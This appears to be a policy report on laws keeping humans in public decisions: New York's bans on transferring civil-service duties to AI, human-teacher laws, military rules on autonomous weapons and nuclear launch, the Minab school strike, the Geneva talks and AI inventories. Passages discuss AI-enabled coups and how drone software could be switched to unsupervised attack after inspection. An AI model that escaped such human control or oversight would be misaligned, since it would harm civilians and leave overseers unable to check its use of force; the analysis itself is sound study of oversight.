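| Software that takes over a county employee's task | Do the job bans apply? |
|---|---|
| Model that scores benefit claims | Yes |
| Language model that drafts refusal letters for an officer to sign | Arguable, because the officer still makes the decision |
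| Language model that writes minutes of staff meetings | Probably not, because the public is unaffected |
| Script that copies records from one database to another | Probably not, because it is basic automation |
| Fixed rule that stops payment when a medical certificate is 30 days late | No |

The Manhattan Institute expects agencies to treat most AI used in casework as covered, because an agency that guesses wrong could face a labour dispute. So far agencies have read the definition narrowly when reporting to the inventory, and only 13 of about 100 listed any AI. But an agency risks little by leaving a tool off the inventory, so its lawyers may well be more cautious when a union could challenge their reading.

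### Laws that require human teachers

Education laws, by contrast, mostly require the teacher to be human but don't protect the number of teachers. California's AB 2370 (2024) requires the instructor of record for a community college course, the person officially responsible for it, to be a person who meets the minimum qualifications for faculty. Illinois's HB 1859 (2025) also requires a qualified person to teach each community college course. It forbids colleges to use AI as the sole source of instruction in place of a faculty member, but allows faculty to supplement their teaching with AI.

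Colleges could easily comply with both laws while AI does most of the teaching. A Californian college could name one qualified instructor for a dozen online classes taught mostly by a chatbot. In Illinois, "sole" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR, because a lecturer who records a short introduction each week is arguably a second source of instruction. CUNY's union has negotiated a contract clause much like California's law. It requires the instructor of record for every course to hold an instructional staff title.

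In 2026 legislators turned to schools. California's AB 2148 will require staff and contractors at public schools to be natural persons from 2027, according to *California passes law to ensure your child is taught* (Banchariya, 2026). Schools can still use AI as a supplement, such as tutoring software. The original bill would have banned AI and educational technology from public schools. A New Jersey bill would also require public school employees to be human, according to *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms* (News 12 New Jersey, 2026).

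In New York, the Salamanca school district proposed using an AI-enabled humanoid robot in science, technology and arts classes. Senator Shelley Mayer, who chairs the state Senate's education committee, responded with a bill, S.10671 (Post Journal, *Bans on robot teachers introduced*, 2026). Florida instead lets children at public and charter schools interact directly with AI teaching tools only if their parents opt in (Saunders, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*, 2026).

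California's AB 2148 is closer to an office rule than to a duties rule. Suppose a school with 500 pupils and 20 teachers buys AI tutors, doubles its class size from 25 to 50 and dismisses ten teachers. The school complies with AB 2148 because every remaining teacher is human. New York's job bans would forbid the dismissals because they displace employees through the use of AI. The AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* recommends a flat rule that AI may not "replace" public school teachers. That rule would probably cover the dismissals too, although a district could blame them on its budget.

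None of these human-teacher laws deals specifically with grading, admissions or discipline. New York's job bans do not mention these tasks either, but cover all three indirectly, because employees currently do this work and the definition of AI includes assessments of individuals in education.

| | AI teaches a course alone | AI grades essays | AI screens applicants or decides on discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
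| California AB 2370 (community colleges) | Barred | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Illinois HB 1859 (community colleges) | Barred | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| California AB 2148 (schools, from 2027) | Barred | Probably allowed as a teacher's tool | Probably allowed if a human employee is responsible |
| New York's job bans (public schools and universities) | Barred if employees teach it now | Barred if employees grade them now | Barred if employees do it now |

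New York's statute restricts AI grading more than most teachers would want. It forbids any use of AI that results in a transfer of duties, with no exception for employees who hand over the work themselves. A teacher who asks a chatbot to grade 30 essays has arguably caused a breach, though her union is unlikely to complain.

### How unions enforce the rule

New York's bans on transferring public jobs to AI do not specify a penalty or an enforcer, so unions have to rely on the ordinary procedures of labour law. If the employer has broken the union's contract, the union can file a grievance, a formal complaint to management. Under many contracts, unresolved grievances go to an arbitrator, a neutral outsider who makes a binding ruling.

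If the employer has changed working conditions without negotiating, the union can instead file an improper-practice charge with the state labour board, the Public Employment Relations Board (PERB). It usually cannot take such a charge to an ordinary court. Randall (2011) describes a case in which an appeal court dismissed a police union's lawsuit because only PERB could hear the underlying dispute.

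The Manhattan Institute found no published dispute under the job bans, but charges often become public only when PERB decides them, a year or more after filing. It is therefore still unknown whether PERB would treat a forbidden transfer as an improper practice in itself or only if the employer had also failed to negotiate.

A dispute in Nassau County, on Long Island, shows how a union might challenge the automation of public work. For ten years, support staff at the district attorney's office had uploaded police records and court outcomes, usually at night and often on overtime. In September 2025 their union, the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), complained to the state's Public Employment Relations Board (PERB) that "a robotic process" had taken over the work, Newsday reported. The union wanted the office to stop using the system and pay members the wages they had lost. Its local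 president, Kris Kalender, told Long Island Press (2025) that the union had found proof by obtaining the county's contracts with the software company, one of which described "a bot to do the work that we do".

The union relied on its contract and on the duty to negotiate, because the job bans did not yet cover counties. The Manhattan Institute suggests that a similar charge could now also rest on the statute. But the statute may not apply, because the definition of AI excludes basic automation, and robotic process automation usually means software that follows a script to copy and file documents as a clerk would. If the bot did use AI, the union would still have to show that the bot could affect the public, perhaps by arguing that a misfiled record could deprive a defendant of evidence. The union would also have to rely on the ban on transferring duties, since the ban on displacement protects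 only non-overtime hours. The older duty to negotiate might serve the union better, because it does not depend on how the software works.

Unions have good reasons to look for breaches. Suppose a bot saves a county $300,000 a year in overtime that 200 employees used to earn. They lose an average of $1,500 each, while a county with 1.4 million residents saves about 21 cents per person. The employees also notice when their work disappears, and they have a union with lawyers. A benefits claimant has none of these advantages. Bowie's *CSEA to county* reports that more than 200 members and supporters rallied against the bot.

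Still, the county had begun paying the software company in August 2023, more than two years before the union filed its charge. A New York bill, S10025, would give unions earlier warning by requiring public employers to notify them at least twelve months before starting to procure AI, according to LegiPlex's summary.

A union also enforces the rule for its members rather than for the public. It can overlook a transfer that its members like, or settle a case for pay and leave the AI in place. Even when it wins, the usual remedy is to restore the work and the wages. The job bans don't entitle a claimant to a new decision because AI took over an officer's duty.

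### The productivity objection

The Manhattan Institute argues that the law blocks "almost any productivity improvements" from AI, because most of the gains come from moving routine tasks from people to software. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day.

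In both cases, however, people kept their jobs and worked faster with help. Whether New York forbids this depends on how broadly "duty" is defined, which the statute leaves open. Take an officer who handles 15 benefit claims a day and spends 12 minutes writing the letter for each, or three hours a day. If AI drafts the letters and she spends four minutes checking each one, she saves two hours. If her duty is handling claims, she still performs it, and the office can use that time to shorten its backlog. If drafting letters is itself a duty, the office has broken the law even though she has lost nothing.

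The objection is therefore overstated for assistants, at least on the first reading. It is much stronger for agents that can handle a claim from application to payment, because they now offer the largest savings and using them is the clearest case of a transfer. An office that used an agent for routine claims and moved its officers to difficult ones would breach the law even if it kept everyone on full pay.

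The Empire Center, another critic, cites the effect of earlier technology on state jobs. New York State employed about 43,400 office and clerical workers in 1988 and about 14,700 in 2023. More than 4,600 of the 1988 workers were senior stenographers, and few people would want the state to have kept them all. Today's definition of AI would not have protected most of these jobs, since a word processor isn't AI. But the figures show how expensive preserving existing duties for decades could become. The 2028 expiry date limits that cost, because legislators will have to decide whether to renew the bans.

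The unions defend the law partly as protection against layoffs. An officer of the Public Employees Federation told legislators, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems". That is an honest justification, and a ban on displacement serves it well. But protecting workers from layoffs does not require banning the transfer of duties when nobody loses a job, pay or hours.

Supporters also appeal to the public interest. NYSUT argued that human decision-making must come first where public employees make decisions that could alter people's lives. Luke Waltzer, who directs a teaching centre at CUNY, wants decisions to be made by people who can justify them. Gonzalez says the law combines labour protection with transparency. These arguments better support the human review and assessments that New York repealed. The ban on transferring duties keeps the job of deciding claims with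 the officers who do it now, but it doesn't require them to read the files.

A stronger public argument for keeping people in these jobs comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that a government answers to people partly because it needs their work. Legislators who agree would be accepting some lost productivity in exchange for a safeguard. But this argument fits New York's law poorly, because such a safeguard would have to outlast 2028 and also cover rule-based software that can replace clerks just as completely.

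Kalender's position is more flexible than the statute. He told Long Island Press that AI could be useful but "should be negotiated". The ban on transferring duties has no exception for changes a union accepts, and the Manhattan Institute notes that employers cannot bargain it away. A legislature could keep the ban on displacement absolute but allow transfers with the union's agreement. This would permit many useful changes, although a union might agree to transfer work that the public would rather have people do.

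### Work no employee has ever done

The ban on transferring duties covers only those that employees "currently" perform, so it is unclear whether AI can take over the work of employees who leave. Suppose two of a town's six permit clerks retire and AI takes over their share of the applications, without anyone losing a job. The CUNY union's sources support the law but worry that employers could shrink their workforce in this way, whereas the Manhattan Institute, which opposes the law, thinks the ban prevents it. The Manhattan Institute is probably right, because the four remaining clerks still process permits, so this is still a duty that employees perform. If the last clerk retired and the town waited six months before buying the software, it would have a much stronger case that the ban didn't apply.

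Extra work is harder to classify. At least seven county social services departments in New York use AI chatbots, which have helped them handle a rise in calls after benefit eligibility changed, according to Zou. Suppose a county's staff answered 1,000 calls a week, calls rose to 1,600, and a chatbot took the other 600. The union could say that answering calls is an existing duty and that the county has transferred part of it. The county could reply that its staff still answer 1,000 calls a week. PERB would have to decide whether to define a duty by its type or its volume, and the statute gives no guidance.

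Some tasks given to AI are entirely new. If clerks used to recheck 500 files a year and the model that flagged the warehouse worker scores all 40,000 claimants every night, employees did almost none of that work before. The county could keep all its clerks, leave them their 500 files, let the model stop other claimants' benefits, and still comply with a narrow reading of the duties rule. The worker would need the protection of a decision rule, which applies even if no person ever did the job.

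Over time, this gap could matter more than the protection. If an office has 100 human duties, adds ten new ones a year and gives every new one to AI, then after ten years AI will perform half of its duties, even though the office never transferred any from a person.

The ban on future duties, which New York dropped before it took effect, would have narrowed the gap. It covered future duties "ordinarily performed by employees", which is narrower than the Manhattan Institute's description of it as reaching work that nobody had ever performed. It would probably have applied to the county's 600 extra calls, since employees ordinarily answer the phone. It probably would not have applied to scoring 40,000 claimants overnight, which no office ever had the staff to do.

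## Keeping human control over military force

A force rule, which keeps weapons under human control, is much like a decision rule, except that it has to work before the weapon fires because any remedy would come too late. A court can annul an office's refusal to pay an allowance and order it to pay, but nobody can undo a missile strike, and the people it hits seldom have a court to go to.

People can keep control when a president decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon, when an operator selects and attacks a target, and earlier, when analysts and software work out which targets to present to a commander. American lawmakers mostly agree about nuclear launch. They disagree about how much freedom to give weapons that find their own targets, and their proposals are least strict about planning, where AI can influence a decision without making it.

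### From nuclear launch to target lists

A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is the easiest rule on military force to write. In the United States only the president can order a launch, and almost nobody wants a machine to do it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put such a ban in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

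Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's rival bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid the military to use AI to select nuclear targets or for "the execution of launching or detonating" a nuclear weapon. Her wording would probably forbid AI software from working out the order in which missiles leave their silos after the president orders a strike. The committee's wording would allow this, because a person has already made the decision. The ban on AI targeting matters more, because a president with minutes to decide will choose from options that planners prepared in advance. If AI picked the targets in each option, it would already have made much of the decision.

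Neither text bans AI from the early-warning systems that tell a president an attack is under way. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a rule that covered only the launch decision would not have required a person in his job.

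Conventional weapons are harder to regulate because some of them already find targets without help. Gillibrand's bill defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds meets this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a tank its operator chose, attacks only "single targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

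Under Gillibrand's definition, the software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets, rank those the operator has selected and choose when to fire. If an operator selects a column of 12 trucks, the software can decide which to hit first. The bill does not specify how large or loosely defined a "specific target group" can be. The 12 trucks are clearly a specific group. An operator who selects "all military vehicles north of the river" has also chosen a group, but the weapon would then do nearly all the searching.

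In planning, AI combines satellite images, intercepted messages and field reports to propose targets, much as AI in a benefits office recommends decisions. A commander approves each strike, so this process does not make the weapon autonomous. But a commander who gets 60 proposals in an hour has an average of one minute to review each, and the AI has already ruled out every target it didn't propose.

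### What the three wordings would forbid

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomous weapons, requires systems that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is partly deliberate. At international talks in 2018, the United States argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that exercising judgment over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, so a commander can exercise judgment by studying a valley, deciding that only enemy armour is there, and sending a drone to hunt there for two hours.

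The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, prefers "meaningful human control", as do many campaigners. Control is more demanding than judgment because it continues after launch. The person has to be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will attack, and should normally be able to stop it. "Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", but the ICRC has said what it would require in practice. Since 2021 it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others only with limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of the attack.

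An outright ban would forbid every weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own. It is the clearest of these rules, but taken literally, it would outlaw the automatic guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, which can arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot.

| Case | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control" (ICRC's version) | Outright ban on autonomous weapons |
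|---|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a tank that an operator chose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A ship's guns shoot down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden unless exempted |
| A drone searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds | Allowed if senior officials approve the system | Depends on the limits and on whether civilians are nearby | Forbidden |
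| A drone finds and attacks people | Allowed if senior officials approve the system | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An officer approves 60 AI-proposed targets in an hour | Probably allowed | Arguably forbidden | Allowed |

An outright ban on autonomous weapons is the strictest rule for drones but the weakest for AI-generated target lists, because it applies only when a machine selects the target, and an officer formally selects the targets from a list. Even a complete ban could therefore leave AI proposing most of the targets. A requirement for "meaningful human control" could cover cases where the officer spends a minute on each target, but only if lawmakers apply it to the whole targeting process as well as to the weapon.

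None of these wordings sets a minimum number of people. One general could approve missions for 10,000 drones and satisfy the directive, and perhaps the ICRC if the missions were narrow enough. That would leave the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, that a small group would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order. To preserve the chance of refusal, a rule on military force would have to require approval from several people who do not all answer to the same commander. American nuclear launch crews work under a two-person rule, so that no officer can fire alone. Applying that rule to every drone would be impractical, but a legislature could require it for large autonomous attacks and for any use of armed autonomous systems inside the country.

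### American law and the bills of 2026

Existing American law on AI and force consists mostly of policy statements and reporting duties, and none of the provisions described here bans a weapon. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 declares as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. It also requires regular reports to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. An earlier act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09.

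The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. LawAI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act. Because the directive is a policy and not a law, a defence secretary could rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

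Several Democratic senators tried to change this in 2026, including Elissa Slotkin, who introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. Her office's summary of the bill, *AI Guardrails Act*, lists three bans on the military's use of AI: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, mass surveillance at home, and lethal autonomous weapons "without human involvement". The scope of the third ban depends on what counts as involvement. According to the summary, humans should dictate the "left and right parameters" of lethal force. A commander who sets a drone's search area and hours has dictated parameters, so the ban may permit the drone in the valley. A stricter reading would require a person to approve each attack.

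Gillibrand's bill is more specific. It would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or use autonomous weapons, with four exceptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and other platforms against fast or massed attacks, and that target objects, not people;
- the interception of surface-to-air missiles;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

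This list closely follows one in Directive 3000.09, which exempts the listed systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must go through. Gillibrand's bill instead bans other autonomous weapons unless Congress passes a resolution naming the system and its mission, and that permission expires after three years. The defence secretary would have to explain why semi-autonomous weapons could not do the job. Congress could move quickly, since the bill limits Senate debate to ten hours, but a military that wanted a new system during a war would still need a majority in both chambers and, in practice, the president's signature.

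The same bill covers planning. AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that recommends targets, would need written approval from an under secretary of defence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior. The Pentagon would have to test it, keep logs and name an accountable human decision-maker. That person would need the "practical ability" to pause or override the system, and access to the basis for its recommendations as far as technically feasible. Congress would get notice 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. These conditions come much closer to meaningful human review than a bare requirement that a human decide. However, a senior official would approve a category of software only once, and officers might then use it thousands of times.

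The bill also has a drafting flaw. It lists AI for nuclear targeting and launch among the uses that a senior official can approve, but bans both outright three sections later. The ban ought to prevail, but a rule on nuclear weapons should be clear without legal interpretation.

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would permit autonomous weapons that meet design standards. "Ultimate human responsibility" means that a commander or operator can exercise "informed human agency," that is, can understand how the weapon will operate, supervise or stop it, and ensure that its use is lawful. The weapon must also keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and of its operators' actions.

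Two qualifications weaken these duties considerably. The design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the supervision and intervention requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design". Suppose a manufacturer builds an attack drone without a radio link so that the enemy cannot jam it. Nobody can supervise the drone or call it back, and the Pentagon could argue that supervision is not appropriate given the design, in which case the manufacturer's choice would have removed the safeguard. A better clause would make the military justify the missing radio link before buying the drone.

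Kelly's strongest safeguard is testing. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon capable of choosing and attacking targets without supervision before it could be fielded. Testers would have to try to jam and deceive the weapon, and retest it after any significant software update. Kelly would also create a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases where software chose a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired, and so reveal problems that a count of mistaken strikes would miss.

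O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported on June 15 that Kelly had added a provision to the defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's text includes substantial portions of Kelly's bill but mostly follows another by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require the Pentagon to categorise each autonomous weapon and AI capability by the level of human judgment needed to reduce the risk to its own personnel and to civilians. This could give the phrase "appropriate levels" some concrete meaning, although the Pentagon would assign the levels itself, much as Canadian departments score their own software.

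| Proposal | Nuclear launch | Nuclear targeting | Autonomous weapons | AI that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, March 2026 | Banned | Not among its bans | Banned "without human involvement" | Not among its bans |
| Gillibrand, June 2026 | Banned | Banned | Banned, with exceptions | Needs senior approval and notice to Congress |
| Kelly, June 2026 | No specific ban | No specific ban | Allowed after testing and certification | Must allow human responsibility over force |
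| Senate committee, June 2026 | Banned | Not banned | Allowed under rules on judgment, review and testing | General duties on human judgment |

The committee's text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It makes the operational testing office responsible for checking that they work, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If the office lacks the staff to run realistic tests, its certification could easily become a rubber stamp.

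#### The argument in Washington

Supporters of these bills have some unexpected allies. Vice President JD Vance told graduates of the Air Force Academy to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said humans must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Bradley's standard is reliability, which a well-tested autonomous weapon might meet. Vance's remark implies the stronger view that the decision belongs to a person even if a machine would make it well. Slotkin's summary reflects the same view, since it would reserve some decisions for humans "regardless of the merits" of AI.

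Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants AI models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", a position that contributed to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. His position has some merit, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whether a person or a machine chooses the target, and a country that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not. But those laws were written for people who can weigh military advantage against harm to civilians, and a commander can't do that in advance without being able to foresee what a drone will attack.

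#### What happened to the defence bill

Slotkin told NOTUS in June that she expected her legislation to go into the bill's base text, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. The committee then approved the whole bill 18 to 9, with Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly voting against it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Their votes are weak evidence of their views on the AI provisions, because the bill also authorised $1.15 trillion in defence spending and new nuclear weapons.

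On July 14 a motion to begin debate on the committee's bill failed in the full Senate by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026) reports that the House passed its own version later that month by 216 to 212. An earlier House subcommittee draft, published by the House Armed Services Committee, had sections on updating the policy for autonomous systems and on reporting AI incidents. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust limits.

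The House committee released the negotiated bill on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for autonomous systems that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a plan and report on drone formations. Another section covers the leadership and annual reports of the operational testing office.

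These provisions mainly concern buying, developing and testing equipment. They do not show whether the Senate committee's nuclear ban, human-judgment rules or incident reports survived the negotiations elsewhere in the bill, or with what waivers. The December text was also still a bill, so the enforceable American rules remained the directive and the older reporting duties.

### The strike on the school in Minab

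The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. A strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed about 120 children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by November 26, so there was no official public account of how the school became a target or what part AI played.

Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing US officials blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Only the last of these failures is specific to AI, since an officer working from paper maps can also use an old picture or ignore a warning.

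Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). This could be true even if the press reports are accurate, because software can work as designed and still pass on old data. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). Neither statement settles these questions, and both companies have an obvious interest in the answers.

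If Amodei is right about the final decision, the military complied with the simplest force rule, that a human must authorise each strike, and the children still died. A human decision gives investigators someone to question and gives a careful officer a chance to notice that something is wrong, but it does not make the officer's information accurate. If software marks a building as an arms depot from five-year-old pictures, and the building has since become a clinic, an officer who studies the same pictures for an hour may well approve the strike.

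The pace of the strikes doesn't show whether anyone studied the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would suggest rubber-stamping if a single officer approved them all. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours, which seven officers on duty at all times could have managed. An investigator would need to establish how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent and what they saw. The reported over-reliance on AI could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It could also mean that no contrary evidence reached the officer who approved the strike.

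A rule aimed at this kind of error would apply before the final decision. It could require each proposed target to carry the date of its latest image and the source of each claim about it. If the evidence were more than, say, 30 days old, someone would have to check the target again before an officer could approve the strike. The rule could also require any warning that a site might be civilian to appear on the same screen as the recommendation, and a named person to answer it in writing. Gillibrand's bill would partly do this by giving decision-makers access to the basis for a recommendation, but it would not by itself require that basis to be recent.

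Such checks take time, which is a serious objection when the target is a mobile missile launcher that may move within minutes. The objection is much weaker for buildings, because they stay in place and planners can check them weeks before a war starts. A sensible rule would therefore require more evidence for fixed targets than for moving ones, especially in towns.

### The Geneva talks

American law would bind only American forces. The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks operate by consensus, so one government can block an agreement that all the others want.

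The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, Jurist reported. Major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. Delegates instead told a group of government experts to work out an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the experts have drafted it.

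The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Neither government supported immediate treaty prohibitions, but their positions differed somewhat. The United States accepts that new norms could be useful if they are voluntary, while Russia doubts that there is a legal gap to fill.

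Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a binding protocol. Most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting a treaty, and the count comes from an organisation that campaigns for one.

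Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Thöni is partly right, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline. But because the legal form stays open until the end, governments that dislike binding rules can help write the text and then insist that it stay voluntary. Governments that want binding rules may also weaken the text in the hope of winning their support.

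The supporters could negotiate their own treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything the convention's members are likely to agree on, but it would probably begin without the countries whose weapons worry its supporters most.

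### A weapon that changes with a software update

Even if every government signed a binding treaty, each would struggle to check whether the others were complying. In supervised mode, an attack drone's software might find a tank, send a picture to an operator and wait for her approval before attacking. In autonomous mode, the same drone would attack without approval. The difference could be one setting. After an inspection, the crew could load an update that removed the approval step, and the drone would look the same to an inspector who examined it again.

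Older arms control agreements dealt mostly with things inspectors could count. A missile silo is hard to hide from a satellite, and digging a new one takes months. But a force could switch 500 drones to autonomous mode overnight without moving any of them. Watching the drones in battle would not help much, because the damage to a tank looks the same whether or not an operator approved the attack. A drone that keeps attacking while an enemy is jamming its radio would be suspicious, but its owner could say an operator had selected the targets before the link failed.

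Inspecting the software would be more informative, but governments have a strong reason to refuse. The code would reveal how the weapon recognises its targets, which an enemy could use to hide from it or deceive it. Inspectors who had read all the code would also need to confirm that the drones in the field were running the same version. Tamper-evident records of human approvals could help, if a state were willing to share them with its rivals.

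A treaty could instead ban the hardware that makes autonomy possible, but a ban strict enough to prevent a switch to autonomous operation would also prohibit many weapons that an operator controls. A homing missile, for example, which nearly everyone would allow, needs a sensor and a computer that can recognise a target.

Gillibrand's bill addresses the switch by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon only if it does not include "any mode of operation" in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one. The military could not buy a drone with both modes and promise to use only the supervised one. This rule suits domestic inspectors, who can demand the code, the manuals and the contract. But the word "intended" leaves a gap, because a drone might be able to attack alone even if no document describes this as a mode. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report substantial changes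 to a weapon's algorithms when it recertifies the system, and Kelly's bill would require new tests after significant updates. A tiny change to the code can remove a request for human approval, so both rules should define substantial or significant changes by their effect on human control.

Jamming gives armies a legitimate reason to want drones that can switch to autonomous operation. When a drone loses its radio link, it can return home, land, or continue alone. If it always returns or lands, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Kelly's bill calls for fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control under jamming, but an operator 50 kilometres away can't control a drone whose radio link is jammed. A strict rule on force would make the drone break off its attack, and the military would have to accept that some attacks will fail. A looser rule could let the drone finish an attack on a target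 the operator had already selected, but forbid it to look for a new one.

If governments can't check whether their rivals keep humans in control of weapons, each has to guess what the other will do in a war. A government that expects its rival to stop requiring human approval will want its own autonomous software ready, and the rival will then see those preparations as evidence of bad faith. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to confirm this. The promise is still fairly credible, because each leader has strong reasons of his own not to let software start a nuclear war. A promise to keep human approval for drones is less credible, because breaking it could win a battle.

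Binding rules could still change how armies behave by influencing what governments buy and how they train soldiers, and by giving officers a legal ground for refusing an order to switch off human approval. After a war, investigators could sometimes establish a breach from captured drones, logs or witnesses. But before the fighting starts, a government cannot yet determine by inspection whether its rival's drones will attack without human approval.

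## Finding the AI that public bodies use

A government can order its own agencies to disclose their software, but an agency can disclose only what it knows about. For example, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, reports that IRS officials said they had not known ID.me used AI to do this.

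An inspector can check an office rule by reading a list of ministers. To check a decision rule or a duties rule, she first has to find the software that public bodies use, and no single source lists all of it.

| Where she can look | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Systems the agency knows about and considers reportable | Exempt systems, some contractors' AI, anything staff use without permission |
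| Purchasing records | Software and services the agency paid for | Free chatbots, in-house models, AI that a supplier added later |
| Network and account logs | Visits to AI services from office computers, and use of office accounts | Personal phones, AI inside other software |
| Staff reports | What people do with AI in practice | Anything they want to hide or don't recognise as AI |

### Official inventories

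An AI inventory is an official list of the AI systems a public body uses. In the US, the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) requires federal agencies to list AI that is in development, on trial, in use or recently retired, including AI that contractors built. Agencies that are unsure should "err on the side of inclusion".

An agency can report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports. A benefits office could use a language model to summarise every claimant's medical file and, unless it judged the use to be high-impact, disclose only that it uses AI for summaries. An officer who reads only the summary may miss information that the model left out.

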